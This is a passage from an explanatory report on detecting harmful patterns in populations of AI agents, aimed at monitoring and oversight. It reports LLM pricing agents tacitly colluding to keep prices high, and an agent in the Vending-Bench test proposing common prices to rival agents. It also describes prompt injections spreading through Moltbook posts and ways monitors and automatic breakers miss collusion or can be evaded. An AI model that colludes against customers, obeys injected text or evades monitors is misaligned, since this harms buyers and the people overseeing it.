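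Human steering can also distort the baseline that a monitor relies on. Four of Moltbook's accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments Li had collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, although their comments are varied enough that there may have been several operators. A monitor that took its baseline from all the comments Li collected would have drawn much of it from a single script. The busiest account wrote 46,074 comments, which would be about one every two seconds if it wrote them all in a day. A limit on comments per account, which requires no theory of emergence, would have stopped it.

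### Instructions hidden in posts

Posts can also carry prompt injections, which are pieces of text written so that a language model reading them treats them as commands. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that one bot's output becomes another's input on the forum. An agent that obeys an injected command may therefore pass it on. The Norwegian research institute Simula collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from 28 to 31 January. Its *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counts 506 injections among them, about one for every 45 items.

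That count is strong evidence that people or agents were using shared content to reach other agents within 72 hours. It doesn't show how many agents obeyed. In a later harmless test reported by The Decoder, posts linking to the researchers' website drew more than 1,000 agent connections within a week.

The injections may also have come from human instructions rather than emergent behaviour. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* quotes Simula researcher Riegler on the most active manipulators: "They were instructed to have this behaviour." *When Agents Talk* likewise found that people had bypassed agent verification to run spam and injection campaigns.

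### Who could switch Moltbook off

Moltbook's operators closed the whole forum on 1 February because an exposed database had leaked the keys to about 1.5 million agents, not because of anything the agents had said. They set an unusually strict condition for resuming by cancelling every key, so no agent could return until a person had reconnected it. This might also have been a useful safeguard after a harmful outbreak among agents, but it could not ensure that anyone checked an agent's memory or instructions before reconnecting it.

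For smaller problems, Schlicht relied on another AI agent, Clawd Clawderberg, which deleted spam and banned accounts. In an interview reported by Mint's *What is Moltbook?*, he said, "I have no idea what he's doing." The account that posted the purge manifesto appeared to have been deleted by the time Hindustan Times wrote about it, but it is unclear who or what deleted it. The share of comments from the four busiest accounts fell to 0.5 per cent after 5 February. Li attributes the drop to the platform in one place, but elsewhere says only that the accounts stopped.

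*Form Without Function* (2026) reports that hard constraints in the agents' instructions changed their behaviour overnight, while the agents largely ignored softer guidance. The constraints affected posting volume and spam but not the agents' flattering tone or uniform vocabulary, which suggests that the tone and vocabulary came from the underlying models.

Closing the forum stopped the posts, but the agents kept running on their owners' machines, where many also worked as personal assistants or wrote code. Anything they had saved from Moltbook could stay in their memory files. Owners could switch off their own agents, but no central authority governed them all, as in other open networks that Reid and colleagues describe.

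## Laboratory populations: conventions, tipping points and measures of emergence

In a laboratory, unlike on Moltbook, researchers know exactly what instructions each agent has and can test it alone before it meets others. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used both advantages to study how agents form conventions. With three of four models, the groups strongly favoured one convention, although the agents showed no clear preference when tested alone.

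### A convention that nobody chose

The experiment uses the naming game. At each step, software picks two agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chooses a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its own last five rounds, including what its partners chose. The prompt describes a game with one partner and doesn't mention a population, so no agent has a reason to aim for general agreement.

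Every population agreed on a letter anyway. Populations of three of the four models did so by about the fifteenth round, and only those of Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents agreed at a similar speed. When the list contained the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents always settled on A, which is unsurprising because nearly all of them chose A in their first round.

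When the list had only two letters, Q and M, agents with an empty memory chose each about half the time, and none of the small differences was statistically significant.

| Model | First choices of M | Populations that settled on M, out of 40 | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
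| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

For both Llama 3 models, all 40 populations settled on M. Claude's populations split 26 to 14, which is weak evidence of bias, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

Ashery and colleagues traced the preference in Llama 3.1 to the way agents used their memories. After one round, an agent almost always repeated a letter that matched and dropped one that didn't. Agents treated the two letters differently once they had failed with both. An agent that tried M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third round, agents were choosing M 56 per cent of the time overall. More agents then met partners who played M, and matching with them reinforced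 the choice of M.

A single agent therefore lacks the preference only while its memory is empty. A tester who gave one agent the right two-round history would have found it. But five rounds with two letters can produce 1,024 different histories, and the tester would also need to know which ones occur in practice. Ashery and colleagues found that for Llama 3.1 the second round pointed slightly towards Q, which was the wrong answer. This is close to what Bedau means by weak emergence, because the agents' habits determine the result but someone has to run the population to see it. It also suggests that safety tests could easily be improved by testing agents with realistic histories as well as with a blank memory.

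### How many dissenters it takes

Most populations keep a convention once they adopt it. To test how firmly, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful rounds of one letter, then made some agents play the other letter every time. They looked for the smallest group of these committed agents that could get the rest to switch.

The last two columns of the table show how much this varied. One committed agent among 48 could move a Llama 3 population from Q to M, and Llama 3.1 populations made the same move without any. But moving a Llama 2 population away from M took 16 committed agents out of 24, which is a majority. The exact numbers are uncertain because each Llama 3 experiment was run only three times and each of the others ten times. All four models date from 2023 or 2024.

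Centola and colleagues found in 2018, in comparable experiments with people, that dissenters making up about a quarter of a group were enough to change its convention. An operator who set an alarm at 25 per cent dissent would have missed most of the changes in the Llama 3 and Claude populations. The threshold depends on the model, on which convention the group holds and on which one the dissenters promote.

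As with the imaginary mailing list in AI Village, pausing the agents would not undo the change, because the new letter would still be in their memories. With Llama 3.1, even restoring the old memories would not bring back the old letter for good if it was Q, because the population would drift to M again.

*Indirect tipping* (2026) tested conventions for colours, shapes, letters and emotions. It found that the number of committed agents needed to tip a population becomes more predictable as the population grows, and approaches the result of a simple calculation in which every agent meets the population average. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) runs each experiment 200 times and defines the threshold as the smallest share of committed agents that succeeds in at least half the runs.

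*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), by contrast, studied how opinions spread and found that stubborn agents broke up agreement instead of winning the others over. When a tenth of the agents were stubborn, the share of Llama populations that reached consensus fell from 100 per cent to zero, and the share of Mistral populations fell from 91.4 to 9.9 per cent. The result may differ from that of the naming game because the game rewards agents for matching, so they gain by joining a growing minority. The average opinion moved only slightly, so an alarm based on it would have missed the break-up. One based on the spread of opinions would probably have caught it.

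### Did the models already know the game?

The training data of language models contains a great deal of social science, perhaps including work on the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agents may have been repeating what was in that data. They gave 14 models the game's rules, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled. Most models' answers identified a coordination game and stated that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge.

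Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the experiment's code removes competing names after a match, which would make agreement almost automatic. In Ashery and colleagues' description, that rule belongs only to a simple theoretical model that they compared with the agents.

The experimenters answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that recognising a game doesn't mean a model will play it from memory, and that the direction and strength of the group's bias differ from one model to another. The second point is stronger, because knowledge of coordination games could explain why agents agree, but not why they agree on M. The dispute matters less to someone monitoring agents at work than to someone using agents to study people, because a harmful convention does the same damage whether the agents invented it or remembered it. *Mobility,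 Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls the use of agents to study people still unreliable.

### What a pair can show and a single agent can't

The naming game shows that a group can differ from its members, but it doesn't measure how much of a pattern belongs to the group. Information theory offers a way to measure this, using bits as the unit of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The information an agent's behaviour carries about an outcome is how much knowing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

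Suppose a shop keeps two copies of its price list, A and B. Every morning, two agents each pick a copy at random to update. If they pick different copies, the copies don't match and some customers see the wrong prices.

| First agent | Second agent | Do the copies disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | No |
| A | B | Yes |
| B | A | Yes |
| B | B | No |

The four cases are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the outcome is one bit. Suppose a monitor reads only the first agent's log and finds that it picked A. The copies are still as likely to disagree as not, so the uncertainty is still one bit and the log has provided 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The second agent's log on its own also provides 0 bits. Together, the two logs show whether the copies disagree, so they provide 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Programmers call this rule XOR, or "exclusive or". A monitor that checks each agent separately therefore gets no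 information about the fault, even from years of perfect records.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose using this kind of information to define emergence. They divide what two agents' behaviour reveals about an outcome into four parts:

total = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. In the shop, the synergistic part is one bit and the other parts are zero. If both agents always picked the same copy and the outcome depended on which copy they picked, the whole bit would be redundant. Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters to the task.

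The shop is an extreme case. If the first agent picked A nine times out of ten, the second agent's log alone would provide about half a bit of information about the fault, and a good monitor of single agents might notice something. Larger groups are harder to monitor. If three agents each pick a copy and the fault occurs whenever an odd number of them pick B, a monitor would learn nothing about the fault from any two logs. A group of 1,200 agents, about the number that shared the message board in the Hugging Face incident, has 719,400 pairs and about 287 million groups of three. According to Riedl and Rosas, the full decomposition is impractical even for six variables, so researchers measure pairs or compute summaries.

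The formula has four unknown parts, but the data determine only three quantities, so the researcher has to choose a definition for one of the parts, usually redundancy. Several definitions exist, some based on incompatible principles, and Riedl and Rosas don't consider any of them best for every purpose.

### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these measures to agents playing a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better when some adjust more than others.

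Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first explained only the game. The second also gave each agent a persona with an occupation, personality and values. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

Riedl's main measures compare what the group reveals about the next round with what its parts reveal:

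- **Pairs.** How much do two agents' current guesses, taken together, reveal about their next guesses beyond what either reveals alone?
- **The whole group.** How well does the group's current error predict its next error, after subtracting what each agent's guess predicts separately?
- **Groups of three.** How much do three agents together reveal about the group's next error, and is that more than the best pair reveals?

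Small samples tend to inflate such scores, so Riedl compared them with scores from scrambled data. One method shuffles which agent made which guess, which destroys any stable roles. Another shifts the agents' records in time relative to one another, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks any coordination between them.

Corrected scores for pairs and for the whole group were above zero under all three sets of instructions. Only agents told to think about the others showed a clear link between sets of three agents and the group's next error, and even then three agents revealed little more about that error than the best pair did. Riedl interprets this as agents settling on a shared approach, which made the group steadier but left much of their information redundant. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting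 the target.

The instructions changed how the agents coordinated without significantly changing how often they found the number. An operator who tracked only the success rate would have missed the change. In a further analysis, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. Riedl warns that this link is hard to establish because synergy and redundancy both develop while the group is improving.

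When Riedl tested groups one at a time with the whole-group measure, only about 3.5 per cent scored significantly higher than their scrambled data, fewer than the roughly 5 per cent that chance alone would produce at the threshold he used. The evidence for emergence became very strong only when he combined hundreds of groups. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to build an alarm, because an operator usually has one group to watch and needs an answer while it is running.

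A high synergy score isn't necessarily bad, since it may simply mean that agents are dividing up their work well. A low score can also accompany danger, as with the forty clinics whose agents all chose the same supplier, which would score very low on the whole-group measure. Suppose the agents always choose alike between two suppliers, and their choice fully determines whether there is a shortage next week. The group's choice then carries one bit about the shortage, but so does each agent's, so the score is 1 − 40 = −39. Riedl acknowledges that redundancy can push this measure below zero. Here the redundancy causes the danger, so a breaker set to trip on high synergy would not trip.

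### Warning signs before a tipping point

Another approach is to look for signs that a group is about to change, without measuring how its members interact. A tipping point is a level of stress at which a small further change moves a system into a very different state. Many systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Researchers call this critical slowing down and have looked for it in lakes, climate records and animal populations.

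A simple equation shows what to look for:

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

Here *x* is the gap between some quantity, such as the number of unanswered messages in a group of agents, and its usual level. φ is the share of the gap that remains after one step, and the noise is a new random disturbance at each step, with variance σ². If the system is steady, the variance of *x* is the same at every step, so it equals σ² plus φ² times itself. Solving for the variance gives σ²/(1 − φ²).

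| φ | Disturbance left after five steps | Variance of *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33σ² |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26σ² |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50.25σ² |

The disturbances are the same size in every row, but they accumulate as recovery slows. The correlation between one value and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals φ, so it also rises. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) explains this as a system becoming more like its recent past. The average can stay constant throughout, so an alarm on the average number of unanswered messages might not go off until after the change.

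Some changes come without this warning. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes a slow approach to a threshold from a random shock that knocks a system out of a still-stable state, and from conditions that change too quickly for the system to keep up. Slowing down is a sign of the slow approach, which may not occur if six committed agents join a population at the same time. Even when it does occur, the signals may come too late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many variables they may appear only very close to the tipping point.

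The signals can also appear when no tipping point is near. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that variance and autocorrelation can both rise simply because outside disturbances have begun to last longer. A company might cause this by giving its agents longer tasks, so that a busy hour is more often followed by another. Short records also make φ hard to estimate. With 25 weekly observations and a true φ of 0.5, the usual margin of error spans about 0.15 to 0.85. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) cites work with real data from lakes that found the signals had "limited applicability".

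Finally, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, a signal works only if the measured quantity strongly reflects the part of the system that is losing stability. In the naming game, Llama 3 agents that had agreed on M stopped trying Q altogether, while Llama 3.1 agents still tried it now and then. Yet it took only an eighth of the population to overturn M among the Llama 3 agents, compared with more than two-fifths among the Llama 3.1 agents. This compares two models, whereas the theory is about one system changing over time, but it shows that a lack of variation in agents' choices doesn't prove that a population is hard to tip.

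### Tests on populations of agents

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test in which rising variance or autocorrelation served as an early warning of a sudden change in a running population of language-model agents. The nearest work is *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a community of 25 GPT-4o agents. Each day the agents choose where to work, exchange messages, and may give resources away or attack one another. An agent that runs out of resources leaves the community for good. Zhang and colleagues changed the agents' values through prompts and tracked how many survived.

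They then estimated how the population tends to change at each size. A population above a certain threshold tends to return to a stable level, while a smaller one tends to collapse. The distance between the stable level and the threshold shows roughly how many agents the community can lose before it tends to collapse. It was 19 agents in the original community but only 5.4 after the prompts removed benevolence, or concern for others' welfare.

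Zhang and colleagues also analysed critical slowing down, which they use to describe sudden shifts in their simulations. Their experiments compare communities with different values but don't show that anyone could have predicted a single community's collapse by watching it.

The distance to the danger point may be more useful than either signal, because an operator can use it to judge how large a loss would be serious. But estimating it takes many runs, including some that end in collapse. A company could do this with a simulated copy of its agents, but could hardly do it with the agents that run its business. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their thresholds depend on the model and that they designed the community to be short of resources.

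### Someone still has to choose the pattern

In all these experiments, the researchers decided beforehand what to look for. Ashery and colleagues counted letters, Riedl followed the error in a sum, and Zhang and colleagues counted survivors. This made the experiments clear, but none of them tested whether a monitor can find a harmful pattern that nobody had anticipated. If the shop owner had known to check whether the two price lists agreed, a program could have compared them every morning without using information theory.

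Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory doesn't determine which parts, outcome or timescale to use. They recommend checking whether a result holds under different choices, as Riedl did by trying three outcomes. The measure for pairs avoids part of the problem because the outcome it uses is the agents' own next actions, so it needs no separate measure of the group. An operator could use it to detect a link between two agents' behaviour that isn't visible in either log, but would still have to find out what the agents were doing and whether it was harmful.

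Riedl and Rosas also mention software that can learn which group quantity to follow by searching for one that predicts its own future better than the separate parts do. The designer would then have one less decision to make. But the software would still search only the data someone had chosen to record, and a quantity that is easy to predict may have nothing to do with harm. In the naming game, such a search would find nothing once everyone had settled on M, because a letter that never changes carries no information.

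## Pricing algorithms: a harmful pattern that looks normal

Sellers' prices can settle as firmly as the letters in the naming game did, but here customers pay more as a result. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to or communicating with each other. Each one watches the others' prices and responds. Experimenters have produced this pattern with simple learning programs and with language models, and a study of German petrol stations suggests it has also happened in a real market.

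### Why a seller might not undercut

The usual test market has two sellers whose products are similar but not identical and cost $1 each to supply. In each round, both sellers choose a price at the same time. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gives the competitive price as $1.47 and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit as $1.92.

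| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| $1.65 | $1.92 | about $41 | about $20 |

At $1.47, neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. At $1.92, each seller earns 50 per cent more than at $1.47, while buyers pay 31 per cent more per unit and buy 73 units a round instead of 94.

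A seller that cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.65 gains about $7 in that round. But if the other seller responds by charging $1.47 from then on, and the first has to follow, the first earns $11.46 less in every later round than it did before the cut. Undercutting pays only if the seller values each round's profit at less than about 39 per cent of the previous round's. The sellers don't have to agree on any of this, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

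### Programs that learned to retaliate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for every price it could charge in every situation and updates each score based on the profits that follow. Here, a situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. The programs chose from 15 prices, at first randomly and then increasingly by score. They were given no information about demand and could not communicate.

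Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N is the profit at the competitive price and π_M is the profit at the joint-profit price. The gain is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. In the example above, a gain of 85 per cent would mean a profit of about $32 a round.

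High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs can also overcharge by failing to learn. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, programs with no memory pushed prices up even further, even though they couldn't remember a price cut and so couldn't punish one. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. When the team made the programs give much less weight to future profits, the gain fell to 16 per cent, not far above the 12 per cent that the coarse choice of prices could produce by itself. The gain rose a little when they reduced that weight still further, possibly because this also changed how fast the programs learned.

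Economists have since argued over how much the result depends on the way programs learn. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to one challenge that programs that experiment at random learn genuine collusion, even when they update only the score of the price they just charged.

A more practical objection is that the programs learned slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices start to rise much earlier, but a business would still have to price randomly for a long time, during which competitors could exploit it.

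### Language models skip the training

Fish and colleagues avoided this problem by using language models, which are already trained. In their main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each could see both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority but did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a program.

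The researchers ran 21 pairs of agents with each of two prompts. One prompt warned against actions that would undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first led to profits close to the maximum, while the second gave a profit gain of about 55 per cent. Few business owners would expect such a small change of wording to affect their customers so much.

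Fish and colleagues also found evidence that the agents kept prices high to avoid price wars. They rewound their simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had with its own notes.

Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first prompt in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was $1.79 and the profit gain was 43 per cent. The newer model colluded less than GPT-4 had under the same prompt, but it still reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds, so the objection about training time is now weak. The objection that these markets are too simple is harder to answer, and the researchers acknowledge that their market leaves out many complexities of real markets.

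### Less tidy markets

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers instead of the wording. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Patient agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and short-sighted agents over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
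| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Many of the differences found in real markets therefore weaken collusion. But a difference in model size did not, because the larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Going from two sellers to three raised prices, so a competition authority can't assume that adding a competitor will lower them.

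Keppo and colleagues reduced collusion by shortening the agents' horizons. Fish and colleagues tried a similar idea by adding an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones, but the average price barely changed, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. An instruction that should discourage collusion in theory may therefore do nothing, so it needs testing.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs ended up close to the competitive price, which suggests that Calvano and colleagues' result doesn't extend to every algorithm and market. Language-model agents still kept prices high if they set a price every round and saw their competitor's full price history. Their prices became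 competitive when they instead received a summary of past results every 25 rounds and gave a probability of choosing each price.

In some mixtures of the two arrangements, one agent held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win customers before raising it again. Prices kept moving, but they stayed above cost and the market did not become competitive. Collusion may also occur without similar prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market among themselves.

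### Margins at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Germany publishes petrol prices almost as they change, so economists had detailed records from before and after. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study how the software affected margins, the difference between what a station charges and what the petrol costs it.

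Nobody had published a list of stations that used the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred which ones did from the stations' behaviour. They looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met the test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

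Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To allow for this, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt it from the share of its brand's stations that had. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the results when the study was about to be published, in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent where every station had adopted, compared with areas where none had. Reid and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 36 per cent from the published study. An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues gave 28 per cent for areas with two stations.

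The effect was much weaker for stations with no local competitor. That is good evidence that the software changed how stations competed, because a program that only predicted demand better should have helped isolated stations too. Adopters also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Reaction speed was one of the signs used to identify adopters, so the faster reaction is partly a result of the method, and the difference between cuts and rises is more informative. If a station knows that its competitor will match a cut within minutes, it has little to gain from making one.

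The study can't show whether neighbouring stations used the same software or what their programs had learned. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any particular company. But the study makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as a product of artificial markets.

### Why a volatility breaker would not trip

A breaker like the ones on stock exchanges responds to sudden price movements. If two colluding sellers raised their prices evenly from $1.47 to $1.92 over 300 rounds, each step would be about 0.1 per cent. A breaker set to trip when a price moved more than 5 per cent from its recent average would not trip during the rise or after prices settled at $1.92. But if one seller then cut its price to $1.65 to compete, the sudden 14 per cent fall would trip the breaker and halt the only seller offering customers a better deal.

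Petrol prices are no easier to monitor in this way. Suppose petrol costs a station €1.30 a litre, including tax, and its margin is 8 cents. A 40 per cent rise in the margin adds about 3 cents, or 2.3 per cent, to the price, which changes in the price of oil could easily hide.

An individual seller's records may also show nothing wrong, because its agent has followed its instructions and made a profit. As Clark and Ershov explain, competition law in most countries focuses on communication between companies, so a company that independently adopts pricing software breaks no rule even if prices rise. Tacit collusion leaves no messages like those in a test called Vending-Bench. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in that test and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Anyone reading those messages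 could have recognised the scheme.

Comparing prices with a baseline won't reveal collusion if the baseline already includes it. The German study could measure the harm because its records began before the software spread. In an online marketplace where agents set prices from the first day, a monitor would have no competitive period to use as a baseline, so it would treat $1.92 as normal and raise an alarm if the sellers started to compete.

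### What can still detect it

A price screen is a statistical test for patterns that would be unusual under competition. Reid and colleagues suggest looking for synchronised price moves, bids that reinforce one another and matching changes in supply. A marketplace already has the data to run such a screen, but it would get many false alarms. When the price of oil rises, every petrol station charges more, and similar sellers charge similar prices even when they compete. In the example above, the prices match just as closely at $1.47 as at $1.92.

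Screens for matching prices would miss many cases too. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, both programs settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions. In the rest, they charged different prices or moved through a repeating cycle of prices, and usually earned similarly high profits.

Even a fairly accurate screen would flag mostly innocent sellers if collusion is rare. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 groups of competing sellers, of which 100 collude. A screen that catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will raise 575 alarms, 495 of them false.

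Comparing prices with a competitive benchmark tests for the harm more directly, but it requires knowledge of costs and demand. Under Fish and colleagues' formula, sellers in ordinary competition would charge $1.92 if their costs were about $1.53 instead of $1. An investigator who couldn't see those costs would be unable to tell whether the price came from collusion or higher costs. Assad and colleagues had a good estimate of costs and could compare areas with and without the software. Without such a comparison, higher prices that customers willingly pay for a better product or service could look like collusion.

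The deviation test from Calvano and colleagues' experiment is more revealing, because it examines what supports the high price. An investigator gets one seller to cut its price and then watches the others. They will probably cut theirs too, but this doesn't prove collusion, because a seller interested only in the next round's profit would also cut, to about $1.55 if its competitor dropped to $1.65. The difference should appear after the test ends, when competing sellers should settle near $1.47 and colluding ones should climb back towards $1.92. A temporary sale followed by a return to normal prices could still cause a false alarm if the investigator was wrong about what the normal prices were.

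To run this test in a real market, an investigator needs a seller willing to cooperate, or enough natural price cuts to study. Clark and Ershov suggest testing algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Such an audit works best if the simulation resembles the market the agent will enter. For example, Keppo and colleagues' patient agent would look dangerous in a test against a copy of itself but fairly harmless against a Q-learning program.

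Reading a pricing algorithm is much less useful when the algorithm is a language model, because its instructions don't contain a pricing rule. Asking the model about collusion doesn't help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, it replied that it would not help them collude. Bichler and colleagues add that an auditor also has to check details outside the model and the prompt, such as how much price history the agent is given and how often it acts.

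An auditor could also read the agents' reasoning, as Reid and colleagues recommend. Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences from agents' plans, and only 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of those were about avoiding one, but a human manager could write the same thing for ordinary reasons. An alarm that went off whenever an agent wanted to avoid a price war would therefore also flag many cautious sellers.

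### Suspending sellers automatically

Reid and colleagues give an example of how a well-prepared marketplace might watch for matching price rises and automatically suspend the agents involved. The example leaves several of the six questions about a halt unanswered. A slower response that targets the information agents receive might suit the problem better.

| Question | Automatic suspension | A slower alternative |
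|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | Matching price rises | Margins compared with similar markets, with matching prices as a reason to look |
| What threshold trips it? | Not specified | High margins for several weeks that costs don't explain |
| Who or what acts? | The marketplace, automatically | Investigators, after a deviation test |
| What does the halt cover? | The matching sellers' agents | The agents' access to competitors' price histories |
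| How fast does it act? | At once, after the pattern appears | Within weeks |
| How does activity resume? | Not specified | After a change to the agents and a repeat of the test |

Matching prices are too weak a signal to justify an automatic suspension. The rule would also be easy to abuse, since a small seller could copy a large competitor's price rises to get the competitor suspended. Colluding agents could avoid suspension by changing their prices at different times.

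Suspension can also hurt the customers it is meant to protect. If the marketplace suspends both sellers in the example, customers can't buy anything. If it suspends only one, the other has no competitor and, by the same demand formula, would charge about $1.80 and sell 69 units a round. That price is slightly lower than $1.92, but customers would lose one of the two products and buy less than they did during the collusion.

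Tacit collusion causes harm more gradually than a crash, so there is usually time to investigate. Restarting the same agents would not fix the problem, even if their notes and price histories were erased. Fish and colleagues' agents started with an empty record and reached high prices within 300 rounds.

Experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Bichler and colleagues give some support to restricting what agents see, although neither group tested this on sellers that were already colluding. Such a restriction would also be difficult to enforce, because an agent can visit the marketplace as a customer would and record the prices itself. Removing public prices altogether would make it harder for customers to find the cheapest seller.

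The marketplace may have little reason to try. In the example, customers spend about $139 a round at the competitive price and about $141 at the collusive one, so a marketplace that takes a percentage of sales would earn almost the same either way. The sellers have even less reason to report the high price, because they gain from it. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace's rules to require monitoring by every seller, but someone other than the sellers and the marketplace would probably have to check that it was happening.

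## Detectors trained on the messages between agents

People monitoring sellers for collusion can look at prices. Most groups of agents have no comparable figure to monitor, but they do exchange messages. Since 2025, several research teams have trained software to read those messages and identify agents that are behaving abnormally. A detector that learned what ordinary communication looks like might notice a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated. In most of the published tests, however, the experimenters planted the failures themselves.

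### From messages to scores

These detectors usually treat the group as a graph. Each agent is a point, called a node, and a line, called an edge, runs from each agent to every agent it sends messages to. A small language model turns each agent's text into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

The simplest way to score an agent is to compare its vector with the other agents' vectors. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes an agent's average similarity to the whole group and reverses the sign, so that the least similar agent scores highest. Suppose four agents check an invoice and each vector has only two numbers. Similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

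| Agent's reply | Vector | Average similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | (1, 0) | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Approve | (1, 0) | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Approve, with a query | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Pay a different account | (0, 1) | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The fourth agent stands out. BlindGuard itself first passes the vectors through a small neural network, which adds information about each agent's neighbours and the group's average.

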